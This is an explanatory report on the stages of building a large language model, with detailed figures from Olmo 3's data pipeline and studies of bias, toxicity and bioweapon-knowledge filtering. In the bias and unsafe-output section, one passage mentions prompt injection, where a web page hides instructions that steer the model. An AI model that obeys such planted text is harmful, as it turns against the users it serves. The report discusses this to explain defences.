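# Pretraining, instruction tuning, preference alignment and retrieval in building a large language model

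## The stages and how they came to be combined

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Developers build these models in stages. They collect and filter text, train a model to predict it, tune that model on example answers, and then tune it again on judgements of which answers are better. When the model is in use, software often searches a collection of documents and adds what it finds to the model's input before the model answers. Most companies publish little about how they do these steps. One of the fullest public accounts is of Olmo 3, a family of models that the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released in late 2025 with its training data and code.

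### What a language model computes

A model reads and predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For any sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every entry in its vocabulary, a fixed list of typically 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. In an example from *From Tokens to Agents* (Barolo, 2026), a model given the words "The study found that" might assign 8 per cent to "participants", 6 per cent to "women" and 5 per cent to "men", and divide the rest among thousands of other tokens. A program then draws one token at random, weighted by these probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. The loop ends when the program draws a special stop token or the text reaches a length limit. Because each token is drawn at random, the same question can receive different answers.

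Those probabilities depend on the text so far and on the model's parameters, the numbers inside the model that hold what it has learned from its training text. The smaller Olmo 3 has 7 billion parameters and the larger has 32 billion. Training sets their values. The model computes its probabilities for the next token of a training text, a formula gives a worse score the less probability the model assigned to the actual next token, and an algorithm slightly adjusts the parameters in the direction that would have improved the score. After training, the parameters normally stay fixed while people use the model.

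The prompt, which is the text the model receives, changes from one use to the next. Besides what the user typed, it often includes a system prompt with the operator's instructions, earlier messages and sometimes documents. All of it has to fit in the context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at one time, which is about 65,000 tokens in Olmo 3. Apart from using filters or changing the settings of the random draw, a developer can change the outputs only by changing the parameters or the prompt. Every training stage changes the parameters, while retrieval usually changes only the prompt.

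### One request at each stage

The question "Can I take ibuprofen with my blood pressure tablets?" and the answers to it below are invented to show what each stage does to a response. They are not medical advice.

Pretraining takes a model with random parameters and trains it on a very large body of text, trillions of tokens for current models, until it continues text well. Mid-training keeps the same objective but uses a much smaller selection of text, often synthetic and rich in mathematics, code and worked answers, and produces the base model. A base model may well continue the ibuprofen question as a forum thread, in which a second user has the same worry and a third says they have taken both for years. This is a reasonable prediction because questions worded that way often appear on forums.

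*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives real examples of the same behaviour from GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. When asked in French for a story about a frog who travels to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced a list of further story assignments. When asked what a list in some computer code was for, it produced four multiple-choice options. The researchers picked these prompts to illustrate the point, and GPT-3 does answer the coding question about half the time. So the base model already has some of the ability but doesn't use it reliably.

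Instruction tuning supplies that tendency. Developers train the base model on requests paired with good responses, so that it assigns each response a higher probability given the request. The tuned model answers the ibuprofen question, perhaps with a plain yes and a usual dose. But each request is paired with only one good response, so the training data doesn't indicate which of two plausible responses is better.

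Preference alignment adds that information. People, or another model, compare responses to the same request and mark the better one. If they reject the unqualified yes in favour of an answer that asks which tablets the person takes and recommends talking to a pharmacist, training makes careful answers of that kind more probable. If they had preferred brisk reassurance, training would have made that more probable instead. These comparisons are made months before a user asks a question, and they affect the answer through the changes they made to the model's parameters. Some developers follow this with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the reward comes from an automatic check such as a test or a known answer. RLVR suits mathematics and code, but there is no comparably simple check for advice about someone's tablets.

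Retrieval works on the finished model. Before the model runs, software searches a document collection and copies what it finds into the prompt, in this case the current leaflet for the patient's tablets. The model then predicts an answer from the question and the leaflet. If the manufacturer revises the leaflet, the operator replaces the file, and the next answer can reflect the change without any training. If the search returns the leaflet for another drug, the model answers from the wrong text.

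Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, measured how much the documents alone can change the answers. They listed 82 world leaders' posts that had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018. They then asked a trained system who held each post, keeping its parameters fixed and giving it Wikipedia as it stood at one date or the other. When the dates matched, the system named 70 per cent of the 2016 leaders and 68 per cent of the 2018 leaders correctly. Accuracy fell to 12 per cent for the 2016 leaders with the 2018 Wikipedia, and to 4 per cent for the 2018 leaders with the 2016 Wikipedia.

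### How the recipe came together

Others had pretrained models on text before 2018, but today's systems descend from GPT, which OpenAI introduced that year. GPT was designed to use plentiful unlabelled text to make up for a shortage of labelled examples. In *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues first trained a model to predict the text of more than 7,000 unpublished books. They then fine-tuned it separately for each task, such as answering school examination questions or judging whether one sentence follows from another, adding a small output layer each time. The method beat the best earlier results on 9 of 12 tasks, but it produced a separate model for each task, each with its own fine-tuning data.

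Retrieval came from a different line of work. Lewis and colleagues, at Facebook AI Research and two universities, objected that the knowledge in a model's parameters is hard to revise or extend, and that the source of a model's statements is hard to trace. They joined a pretrained text generator of 400 million parameters to an index of 21 million short passages from Wikipedia. Unlike many later systems, theirs involved training. They fine-tuned the generator and part of the search component together, and afterwards only the index was free to change. They suggested a medical index as one use, and added that no outside source is likely to be entirely factual or free of bias.

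Instruction tuning began the move from specialist models to a general assistant. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) took 62 existing datasets, wrote ten instruction templates for each, and tuned a Google model of 137 billion parameters on the mixture. They tested it only on types of task excluded from the tuning, to see whether it had learned to follow instructions in general. Their model, FLAN, outperformed the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither had worked examples in its prompt. Tuning on the same material without the instructions gave substantially worse results, so the variety of tasks cannot explain the whole gain.

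Academic datasets turned out to be a poor match for what people wanted, however. Ouyang and colleagues sorted a sample of requests from OpenAI's customers and found that 45.6 per cent asked for some piece of writing, while the public datasets lean towards classification and short factual answers. Their response was the three-step recipe behind InstructGPT:

1. Contractors wrote model answers for some of about 13,000 prompts used in supervised tuning of GPT-3.
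2. Contractors ranked several outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts, and the rankings served to train a reward model, which scores responses as those people would.
3. Reinforcement learning on another 31,000 prompts, with no human labels, pushed the tuned model towards outputs that the reward model scored highly.

The contractors preferred the outputs of the largest InstructGPT to those of GPT-3 85 per cent of the time. They even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion. Against OpenAI's own supervised baseline, InstructGPT won 73.4 per cent of comparisons and a GPT-3 tuned on FLAN's data won 29.8 per cent. These results reflect the judgements of about 40 people on prompts from one company's users. A separate group, whose judgements had played no part in training, preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate, but Ouyang and colleagues claim only to have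 aligned it to "a specific group of people", mostly their labellers and themselves. The supervised and reinforcement learning runs for the largest model together took under 2 per cent of the computation used to train GPT-3.

Developers have since added to both ends of the recipe. Mid-training now prepares the base model for the later stages. Ai2's mixture deliberately includes instruction data and written-out reasoning, so a modern base model has often seen many examples of questions with answers. At the other end, reinforcement learning on checked answers has produced models that write a long chain of reasoning before they reply. Search has also changed. The 2020 design retrieved passages for every question. In the newer arrangement that Barolo describes, developers train the model to write a structured request that names a tool and what to look for, and surrounding software runs the search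 and adds the result to the prompt. For the ibuprofen question, a model could request the leaflet, read it, and then request a second document on a named ingredient. The model learns to request searches through training, but the results still change only the prompt.

### Olmo 3 in days and dollars

Developers vary considerably in how much they make public. According to Barolo, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google usually disclose a few basic facts, such as the date when data collection stopped, but keep the detailed composition of the data private. Others release a model's parameters, or weights, without the data. According to its release announcement, Ai2's Olmo 3 comes with the data, code, weights and intermediate checkpoints for the whole sequence of stages, which makes it possible to trace a behaviour back towards its source. Olmo 3 is small compared with the largest commercial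 systems, whose practices may differ.

Several finished models can be built from one base model. Olmo 3 Instruct gives short, direct replies, while Olmo 3 Think writes out its reasoning before answering. Both go through instruction tuning, then preference alignment, then reinforcement learning. The preference alignment stage uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. A research version, RL-Zero, applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model, so the usual sequence is not technically necessary.

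The technical report *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) accounts for the time spent training the 32-billion-parameter Think model on a cluster of 1,024 Nvidia H100 GPUs.

| Stage | Training material | Processors and time |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 5.5 trillion tokens | 512 GPUs for 9.5 days, then 1,024 for 35 days |
| Mid-training | Two parallel runs of 100 billion tokens each | 512 GPUs per run; about 1.5 days with merging and evaluation |
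| Long-context extension | 100 billion tokens, including many long documents | 1,024 GPUs; about 1 day |
| Instruction tuning | Example answers with reasoning | Four trial runs on 256 GPUs each; about 2 days with evaluation |
| Preference alignment | Pairs of better and worse responses | 64 GPUs per run; 18 hours for a full set of trials, spread over several days by faults in the cluster |
| Reinforcement learning | Prompts in mathematics, code, instruction following and chat | About 5 days, at least one of them lost to faults |

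The whole process took about 56 days, roughly 47 to finish the base model and 9 for post-training. At $2 per GPU-hour, it would cost $2.75 million. This figure excludes the research behind the training recipe, which Ai2 had already worked out on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer. It also excludes Olmo 3.1 Think, for which Ai2 continued the reinforcement learning for another 21 days on 224 GPUs, adding roughly $226,000 at the same price.

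Post-training took Ai2 nine days, about a sixth of the total time, whereas InstructGPT's post-training used less than a fiftieth of the computation. Time and computation are different measures, and much of Ai2's time went to evaluation, faults and repeated runs. Ettinger and colleagues say the runs had to be repeated because theory, especially for reinforcement learning, is not developed enough to predict good settings for a new base model.

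### Bias and unsafe output

Bias in a language model is a systematic tendency to treat or portray people differently, or to favour some viewpoints, for reasons the task does not justify. A model that gave men and women with the same prescription different advice about ibuprofen would be biased, even though the fault would appear only when the answers were compared. An unsafe output, which can be identified from a single response, is one that would contribute to harm if someone read, believed or acted on it, such as abuse, help with violence, or a confident assurance that two drugs are safe to take together when they are not.

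A model can become less toxic without becoming less biased. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT produced about 25 per cent fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful language, but the advantage disappeared without that request. InstructGPT did no better than GPT-3 on two tests of bias, which check whether a model assigns a higher probability to one of two paired sentences.

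Unsafe outputs also differ in where they come from, and so in what might prevent them. A harmful disposition is a tendency, fixed in the parameters, to respond badly to ordinary requests, such as by reassuring everyone who asks about combining drugs. Harmful knowledge is information in the parameters that someone could use to do harm. A model may contain such knowledge without having a harmful disposition. For example, pharmacists need to know which medicines are dangerous together, but a poisoner could use the same facts.

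A harmful input is text in the prompt that leads the model to a bad output. It may be a leaflet ten years out of date, a web page with hidden instructions (prompt injection), or a user's request for abusive text. Filtering the training data can remove knowledge, and preference alignment can change dispositions, but neither controls what the prompt will contain. Better instruction-following can make a harmful input more effective. For example, InstructGPT's outputs were much more toxic than GPT-3's when the prompt explicitly asked for toxic text.

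## How a web crawl becomes training data

Most of Olmo 3's pretraining text comes from Common Crawl, a non-profit that regularly copies large parts of the public web and lets anyone download the copies. Ai2 began with 104 of these crawls, which run from mid-2013 to December 2024 and hold 252.6 billion documents. Each document is one copy of one page, so a page that stayed online for ten years can appear dozens of times. After Ai2 discarded poor pages and removed duplicates, 9.7 billion documents remained, or about 4 per cent. They became the largest source for Dolma 3, Ai2's pretraining dataset, which also includes scientific PDFs, code and other text. Ettinger and colleagues give a count for each step.

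### Discarding pages by rule

A saved web page is computer code with readable text scattered through it. A program extracts the text, and the page is then kept or discarded based on a series of simple rules.

The first rule removes the 0.9 per cent of documents whose web address contains a word from a blocklist aimed at spam and adult sites. Length rules remove the 40 per cent that are very short or very long. Another 22 per cent have too many symbols or too few letters, and 12.5 per cent contain too much repeated text. The pipeline then deletes individual lines that are full of digits or contain stock phrases such as "items in cart", and drops a page if little text remains (2.8 per cent). Next, it removes pages if a language detector puts the probability that they are in English below 0.65 (2.4 per cent). The last rule drops pages with fewer than five sentences, and pages where at least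 a fifth of the sentences look suspicious, for instance because so many words are capitalised (3.7 per cent). A page that breaks several rules is counted only under the first one it breaks, so these percentages partly reflect the order in which Ai2 applied the rules.

These rules left 38.8 billion documents. They are crude but cheap, and the whole step cost about $11,300 in rented computing. Because they check only the form of a page, they remove an accurate answer that is two sentences long but can keep a long, fluent page of false medical advice.

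### Removing copies

The remaining documents included many copies, because Common Crawl revisits the same sites and sites republish each other's text. Ai2 removed the copies in three passes.

The first pass found exact copies. For each document, a program computed a hash, a number calculated from its text. Identical texts always produce identical hashes, so the program could compare short numbers instead of whole pages. Removing the copies cut the collection by 67 per cent, to 12.8 billion documents.

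A hash changes completely when a single character changes, so the first pass misses near-copies, such as the same ibuprofen leaflet published by two pharmacies under different headers. Jaccard similarity measures how alike two such pages are. Each page is split into all its overlapping runs of five tokens, and the number of different runs that occur in both pages is divided by the number that occur in either. If each page has 1,000 different runs and they share 900, the similarity is 900/1,100, or 0.82. Ai2 set its method to look for pairs at 0.80 or above.

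Checking every pair among 12.8 billion documents would take about 80 billion billion comparisons. A method called MinHash avoids nearly all of them. It uses a formula to turn each five-token run into an effectively random number and keeps only the smallest number for each document. Among all the runs in the two leaflets, each is equally likely to produce the smallest number. The leaflets have the same minimum only if they share the run that produced it, so the probability of a match equals their Jaccard similarity.

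One match is weak evidence, so Ai2 used 286 such numbers per document, arranged in 26 groups of 11. Two documents become candidates if all 11 numbers agree in at least one group. For a pair with similarity s, the probability of this is 1 − (1 − s¹¹)²⁶, which is about 90 per cent when s is 0.8, 9 per cent when it is 0.6 and 1 per cent when it is 0.5. The program can sort documents by their groups of numbers and ignore every pair that matches in none of the groups. A second check then removed false matches among the candidates, and Ai2 kept the most recently crawled version of each document. This pass removed 23 per cent of the documents and left 9.8 billion. It probably missed some copies, since Ai2 split the documents into 32 parts and searched each part separately.

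The third pass searched for any stretch of text of 500 bytes or more, roughly 80 words of English, that occurred more than once, such as a cookie notice or standard footer shared by otherwise different pages. This cut the text by 14 per cent but removed few whole documents, leaving a total of 9.7 billion.

Removing copies so thoroughly discards a signal of quality. Ettinger and colleagues cite earlier evidence that pages with many copies tend to be slightly better, but they accepted the loss because they wanted to decide for themselves which text the model would see more than once. In *K2-V2*, which documents another fully open model, the K2 Team (2025) took the same approach to duplicates but recovered some of the signal. They recommend repeating documents according to quality, and use the number of years a document has stayed on the web as a simple sign of quality.

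### Sorting by topic and quality

Ai2 next sorted the documents into 24 topics, such as politics, health and software development, using a small, fast classifier trained on examples labelled by larger language models. The resulting topic labels are approximate. On 20,000 test documents, the classifier's precision and recall were both about 76 per cent, and it found only 57.5 per cent of the pages labelled as adult content.

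A second classifier scored quality. To train this kind of classifier, developers collect one set of documents they regard as good and another they regard as ordinary or poor. The classifier learns which words and short phrases are more common in the first set, then scores each new document by how closely it resembles that set. The choice of examples determines what counts as quality, because no one defines it in words.

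Ai2 took its positive examples from four datasets. ELI5 consists of questions and answers from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. OpenHermes-2.5 and UltraChat-200k contain requests and replies that mostly came from OpenAI's models, and WildChat-1M contains real people's conversations with ChatGPT. The negative examples were 30 gigabytes of web text from a collection that had already been through basic filtering.

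A high score therefore means that a page reads more like an explanation or a chatbot's reply than like an average web page. It does not measure accuracy. A clear article on how ibuprofen affects blood pressure would probably score high, while a parish newsletter or a poem might not, though neither is bad writing. Favoring high-scoring pages can also change whose writing and which views the model learns from.

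Within each topic, Ai2 ranked documents by score and divided them into 20 tiers of equal size. A page about football was therefore compared with other pages about football, not with physics tutorials. This produced 480 groups of documents, and Ai2 could decide separately how much of each to use.

### Choosing the mix

The cleaned data, together with scientific PDFs, code and other sources, came to 9.3 trillion tokens. Ai2 wanted a training set of about 6 trillion, so it had to decide how much to take from each source and topic. Testing the options on full-sized models would have cost far too much, so it tested them on very small ones.

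Ai2 trained many models of 30 million parameters, each on 3 billion tokens with a different mix of data. As a rule of thumb, it trained five models for every category, which would mean 120 models for the 24 web topics. It then measured how much probability each model gave to the correct answers on a set of tests, using a score in bits per byte, where lower is better. For each test, a regression estimated how the score depended on the share of each category, so Ai2 could predict the scores of mixes it had never tried. A search program then looked for the mix with the best average predicted score.

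The search had to limit repetition because earlier research had found that the benefit of repeating text to a model falls quickly after several passes. Ai2 avoided repeating any category more than about four to seven times, which limited how much of the mix a small source could fill. For example, Ai2 had 34.1 billion tokens of mathematical web pages, and even seven repeats would fill only 4 per cent of the mix.

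The chosen mix had a much larger share of science and software material than the web does. In a trial with models of 1 billion parameters, it improved the average score by 0.056 bits per byte (lower is better) compared with the natural proportions, although 13 of 54 tests got slightly worse. The results also depend on which tests the developer optimises for. When Ai2 optimised for code alone, the code score improved from 0.592 to 0.481, but when it optimised for question answering alone, the code score improved only to 0.535.

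However, the best data mix for small models may not be the best for a large one. Microsoft AI, in *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), compared a mix that was about half code with one that favoured science and mathematics. Small models trained on the science mix were better at predicting unseen scientific text. The company then trained a much larger model on each mix, using about 20 trillion tokens. The science mix led at first, but partway through training the code mix overtook it on the same test. Microsoft AI suspects the cause was two scientific sources with many near-copies and little variety, which made up 11.8 per cent of the science mix and 0.3 per cent of the code mix. A large model may soon have learned all it could from them. Even if that explanation is wrong, the reversal is a reason for caution about Dolma 3. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 is about a thousand times the size of the models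 that Ai2 used to choose its mix, and the follow-up trials that Ettinger and colleagues describe stop at 1 billion parameters.

### Repeating the best pages

The mix sets how many tokens to take from each web topic, but not which pages to take them from. The usual method is to keep every page above a quality cut-off and use each one equally often. Ai2 instead dropped the lowest-quality 40 per cent of each topic and used the better remaining pages more often, up to seven times for the top 5 per cent.

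For example, a topic might have 100 billion tokens and follow one of the curves Ai2's formula allows, in which the rate grows with the square of a page's distance above the 40 per cent line.

| Quality within the topic | Tokens available | Average times used | Tokens in the mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom 40% | 40 billion | 0 | 0 |
| 40% to 60% | 20 billion | 0.3 | 6 billion |
| 60% to 80% | 20 billion | 2.0 | 39 billion |
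| 80% to 95% | 15 billion | 4.8 | 72 billion |
| Top 5% | 5 billion | 7 | 35 billion |

The topic supplies about 152 billion tokens of training text, and almost a quarter of them come from the best 5 per cent of its pages. An average below one means the mix includes only some of the pages in that range. If the chosen mix included fewer tokens from this topic, Ai2 would use a steeper curve.

Ai2 tested the method on models of 1 billion parameters against four simple cut-offs, which ranged from keeping the top half of pages to keeping the top 5 per cent. Repeating by quality scored better than all four in question answering, mathematics and code. In mathematics, it scored 0.740 bits per byte, where lower is better, compared with 0.843 for the best cut-off.

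The full training set contained 5.93 trillion tokens. The smaller Olmo 3 model trained on all of it, and Ai2 stopped training the larger one at 5.5 trillion.

| Source | Tokens available | Tokens in the mix | Share of the mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages (Common Crawl) | 8.14 trillion | 4.51 trillion | 76.1% |
| Scientific and academic PDFs | 972 billion | 805 billion | 13.6% |
| Code from GitHub | 137 billion | 409 billion | 6.89% |
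| Mathematical web pages | 34.1 billion | 152 billion | 2.56% |
| Papers from arXiv, with their formulas | 21.4 billion | 50.8 billion | 0.86% |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.69 billion | 2.51 billion | 0.04% |

On average, the model trained on the code three times and on the mathematical pages more than four times. About 3.15 billion of the initial 252.6 billion web documents, or just over 1 per cent, contributed at least some text.

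### Personal information and test questions

The PDFs needed a separate check, because people put documents online that they never meant for a wide audience. Ai2's crawler collected 238 million PDFs, mainly from academic sites. It followed sites' instructions for crawlers and did not bypass paywalls. After extracting the text and removing duplicates, Ai2 had 156 million documents.

Searching these PDFs for names and employers could flag both conference papers and bank statements, though only the papers were written to be published. Ai2 therefore considered whether people normally intend each type of document for the public. One language model checked the first page for identity numbers, login details, or sensitive facts linked to a named person. A smaller model classified the type of document from its first 5,000 characters. Rules then combined the two results, so that a paper with personal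 details could stay but a bank statement with the same details was removed. This removed 4.9 per cent of the PDFs, though personal details that first appear deep inside a long document could still get through. After further quality rules, 108 million PDFs remained.

Ettinger and colleagues don't describe checking ordinary web pages for personal information. But the K2 Team removed such information from its web text, and Microsoft AI says it screened its entire corpus.

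Developers test models with public sets of questions, many of which are also on the web with their answers. A model trained on them may score well by recalling the answers, in which case the score is a poor measure of its ability. Removing such questions from training data is called decontamination.

Ai2 wrote a program to remove training documents that contain test questions. It samples short word sequences from each document at regular intervals and looks them up in an index of all the test questions. When it finds a match, it checks the words on either side and scores how much of the question is present, giving rare sequences more weight than common ones. A matching answer nearby raises the score. If the score passes a threshold, the program removes the document. The first version failed on two reading tests, SQuAD and DROP, partly because their questions are short and refer to a long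 passage. Ai2 then changed the program to match questions, answers and passages separately.

Ai2 removed test questions mainly from the data for mid-training and the long-context stage, citing evidence that models memorise most strongly near the end of training. The much larger pretraining set may therefore still contain some.

### Text written by other models

Developers disagree about whether pretraining data should include text written by language models. Microsoft AI excluded it because the company wanted its model to learn from human knowledge rather than by imitating other AI systems. It trained its base model, which has about a trillion parameters and uses about 35 billion of them for each token, on 30 trillion tokens of publicly available and licensed human writing.

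Microsoft AI removed AI-written pages from its web training data and did not use models to generate any text for it. The company's own crawl began with about 1.2 trillion pages. Rules against adult, pirated and otherwise unwanted content reduced these to 794 billion, and removing exact copies left 423 billion. The company also scored pages with a detector for AI-written text, inspected suspicious sites by hand and removed those with a lot of it. Outsiders cannot tell how much the detector misses, because it is proprietary. Models still helped to select the text. For scientific pages, a language model decided which sections to keep but could not add words.

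The K2 Team did the opposite, having a small language model write questions and answers about existing web documents and adding roughly 950 billion words of them to its pretraining data. The team argues that synthetic text is effective when derived from real documents. Ai2 falls between the two. It saved its synthetic questions and answers for mid-training, but its web pipeline has no step for detecting AI-written pages, and its crawls continue for two years after ChatGPT's release. Ai2 also trained its quality classifier partly on chatbot replies, so the classifier may rank AI-written pages highly.

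The final mixtures also differ widely. Code makes up 54.6 per cent of Microsoft AI's training tokens and general web text 14.9 per cent, whereas Dolma 3 is three-quarters web pages. Some of the gap arises because Microsoft AI counts scientific and mathematical web pages separately from general web text. Like Ai2, Microsoft AI limits repetition, and it makes at most eight passes over any dataset.

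### What developers have to disclose

Anyone can download Dolma 3 and search it for a particular page. Microsoft AI publishes proportions like those above but withholds the full list of its datasets and suppliers, citing privacy, legal, safety and competitive reasons.

European Union law requires something between the two. Under the AI Act, companies that provide general-purpose AI models must publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content they used for training. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets a minimum for every summary. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, developers who take data from the internet must list the websites that supplied the most and post the list on their own sites. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026)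 explains that the summaries should help people exercise their rights, particularly over copyright and personal data. A newspaper, for instance, could find out whether a company had drawn heavily on its articles.

Compliance has been poor so far. The most prominent problem Blankvoort and colleagues found was that many summaries were not available. A later survey, the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, located 80 summaries and found that many were vague, incomplete or hard to find. The compliance rate can't be calculated from that count alone, since it does not show how many models should have had a summary. Researchers writing in Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers Are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* suspect some of the largest companies of disclosing as little useful information as they can while appearing to comply. They also question whether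 the companies that signed the EU's voluntary code of practice are keeping their commitments.

Enforcement began on 2 August 2026. According to the AI Accountability Lab, which cites the news outlet Euractiv, the Commission's AI Office is now investigating the summaries, and companies that break the rule risk fines.

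## Bias, toxicity and dangerous knowledge in training data

Text that gets through cleaning can still cause harm in four ways. Some groups write far more of it than others, so a model learns less about how everyone else speaks and lives. Some of it insults or stereotypes people. Some contains knowledge that could help a person build a weapon. And someone may have planted documents to make the model misbehave. Filters are the usual remedy, but a filter that reduces one problem can make another worse. For instance, a rule against pages with insulting words also removes pages by people who write about being insulted.

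### Who writes the text, and what it says about people

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) examined C4, a cleaned version of Common Crawl that Google built to train its T5 model. It looked up where 175,000 of C4's pages were hosted and found 51.3 per cent on servers in the United States. India has one of the world's largest English-speaking populations, but it hosted 3.4 per cent as many pages as the United States, and Nigeria hosted 0.03 per cent as many. These figures are approximate because people often use servers in another country.

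Dialects within a country can be just as scarce. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, searched 12 open corpora for African American Language (AAL), a variety of English with its own grammar that many Black Americans speak. Their classifier labelled 0.07 per cent of documents as AAL in C4, 0.12 per cent in Dolma (which Ai2 used for its first Olmo model) and 0.02 per cent in the main Olmo 2 mix. The audit predates Dolma 3.

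Even these shares may be too high. Three native speakers read a sample of the C4 texts and found features of AAL in only 23 to 45 per cent, depending on the classifier's confidence. Many of the others were lists of search terms and rappers' names. The readers thought just over half of the texts with AAL features probably didn't come from native speakers. Most of those looked machine-made, and some were companies' social media posts imitating the dialect. The readers judged that about a quarter of the texts reinforced stereotypes, but they agreed on this no more often than chance, so that figure is only a rough estimate.

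How a group is described in a corpus can matter as much as how often it appears. Dodge and colleagues posed 294,000 questions to a model built on T5, each forcing it to choose between people of two ethnicities, such as whether an Arab or a Jewish woman was the bad driver. The model tended to favour Jewish people and disfavour Arab people. In C4, 73.2 per cent of the emotionally loaded words in paragraphs mentioning "Jewish" were positive, compared with 65.7 per cent for "Arab". The gap was smaller in pages from the New York Times and absent in pages from Al Jazeera.

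This finding is a correlation, and Dodge and colleagues would have had to train another model on a different mix of pages to show that the text caused the bias. They suggest that choosing sources carefully might reduce such a gap, but expect it to be very hard to control many biases at once this way.

### Bias that filters add

C4's developers dropped every page containing any word on a blocklist originally compiled to keep offensive suggestions out of a search engine's autocomplete. According to Dodge and colleagues, the rule removed 42 per cent of documents in African American English and 32 per cent of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2 per cent of those in White-aligned English. One reason is that the list includes words that are slurs when outsiders use them but ordinary among the people they describe.

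The blocklist also removed a lot of harmless material. In a sample of 100,000 removed documents, only 31 per cent belonged to groups of pages that were largely sexual. Other groups concerned medicine, science, law and politics. Olmo 3's pipeline avoids some of this damage because Ai2 checks its blocklist only against web addresses.

Quality filters can exclude some people's writing even without a list of forbidden words. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the filter OpenAI described for GPT-3, which scores a page by its resemblance to Wikipedia, books and popular news articles. They ran it on 910,000 articles from 1,410 US high school newspapers, which they could match to census data. Newspapers from larger schools, and from wealthier, more educated and more urban areas, tended to score higher.

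Subject and style both affected the score. With other features held equal, an opinion piece about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher than one about food. Writing in the first or second person lowered the score by 5 points. High scores did not track the factual accuracy of news sources or the award of literary prizes. The newspapers all used the same website template, so they are not a representative sample of student writing, but the study shows that a filter can unintentionally favour some communities.

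Ai2 ranks text within each topic, which removes the preference for some subjects over others but leaves preferences for a style. Its classifier also learned from different examples than the GPT-3 filter did, so its biases may differ.

Newer filters show a similar pattern. Deas and colleagues tested 16 automated language, toxicity and quality filters on web documents, and 13 were more likely to remove AAL than mainstream White English. But they chose documents that the dialect classifier had labelled as AAL with at least 80 per cent confidence, and in C4 the native speakers found AAL features in fewer than a third of such documents. Some filters may therefore have rejected search-term spam rather than the dialect.

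Developers may not notice such losses, because they judge filters by test scores. According to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), the team behind the open corpus DCLM chose its quality classifier because it led to higher scores on general tests such as MMLU, which covers 57 academic subjects. Deas and colleagues argue that such tests are unlikely to contain African American Language (AAL), so removing it from the training data does not lower a model's scores.

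In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) ran four filters, including C4's blocklist and the toxicity classifier from the original Dolma, on sentences from a 2024 crawl. Among the sentences that at least one filter flagged, the blocklist flagged 76.8 per cent of those that mentioned transgender people and 48.5 per cent of those that mentioned cisgender people. It flagged 61.4 per cent of those that mentioned women and 47.3 per cent of those that mentioned men. These percentages leave out every sentence that no filter flagged, so they are not removal rates for the whole crawl.

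The filters also differed greatly. Of the flagged sentences about Central Americans, the blocklist caught 99.3 per cent and the Dolma classifier 8.1 per cent. A separate list of racist and misogynist slurs flagged transgender people slightly less often than cisgender people. So the evidence of bias is strongest for the blocklist.

Stranisci and colleagues also asked two linguistics students to review 500 sentences. The students would have kept 88.5 per cent of the text that the filters flagged, including a description of how a doctor examines a wart, which the Dolma classifier had marked as toxic. The sample deliberately included many sentences that the filters disagreed on, so they might do better on ordinary text.

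Filters also miss harmful text. In one test, *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) found that most toxic sentences remained after quality filtering. Tools designed to find toxic text also disagreed with each other. A second tool marked only 35.8 per cent of the sentences that one classifier had marked as harmful.

### Removing dangerous knowledge

Knowledge about biological weapons is easier to filter out than prejudice because it comes from a small and fairly distinct set of documents. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), written mainly by researchers at the non-profit EleutherAI and the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested whether removing those documents could protect models whose weights anyone can download. Safety training protects such models only weakly because whoever downloads them can retrain them.

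The filter used a list of technical terms that a language model had extracted from 24,453 biology documents. It kept any training document with fewer than two of these terms. The strong version removed all the others, which were 8.4 per cent of the pretraining documents and 9.4 per cent of those in a shorter final phase similar to mid-training. A weaker version sent the final-phase documents with two or more terms to a classifier trained on expert-labelled examples to separate weapons-related text from ordinary biology. This version removed only 5 per cent of the final phase. Filtering added less than 1 per cent to the computation used for training.

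O'Brien and colleagues trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without the filter. They tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions about facts related to biological weapons but not themselves dangerous. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent on this test, while random guessing would score 25, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version that scored each answer separately, so that a model could not compare the options.

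The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version. Filtering also lowered multiple-choice scores, but by less than circuit breaking, a post-training method that disrupts a model's internal processing of chosen topics. Tests of general knowledge and common sense showed no clear loss.

Filtering was much harder to undo than circuit breaking. The researchers trained the models further on about 300 million tokens of biology papers, for up to 10,000 steps, and the filtered models still resisted acquiring the missing knowledge. This was more than ten times as much retraining as earlier safeguards had withstood. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text was enough to undo circuit breaking but had no effect on the filtered models.

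This protection is modest in absolute terms. Retraining took less than a day on two processors, and anyone able to do that could probably train for longer. O'Brien and colleagues think suitable text would be harder to obtain than computing power. Building the WMDP questions and documents cost more than $200,000, and truly dangerous material would require rarer expertise.

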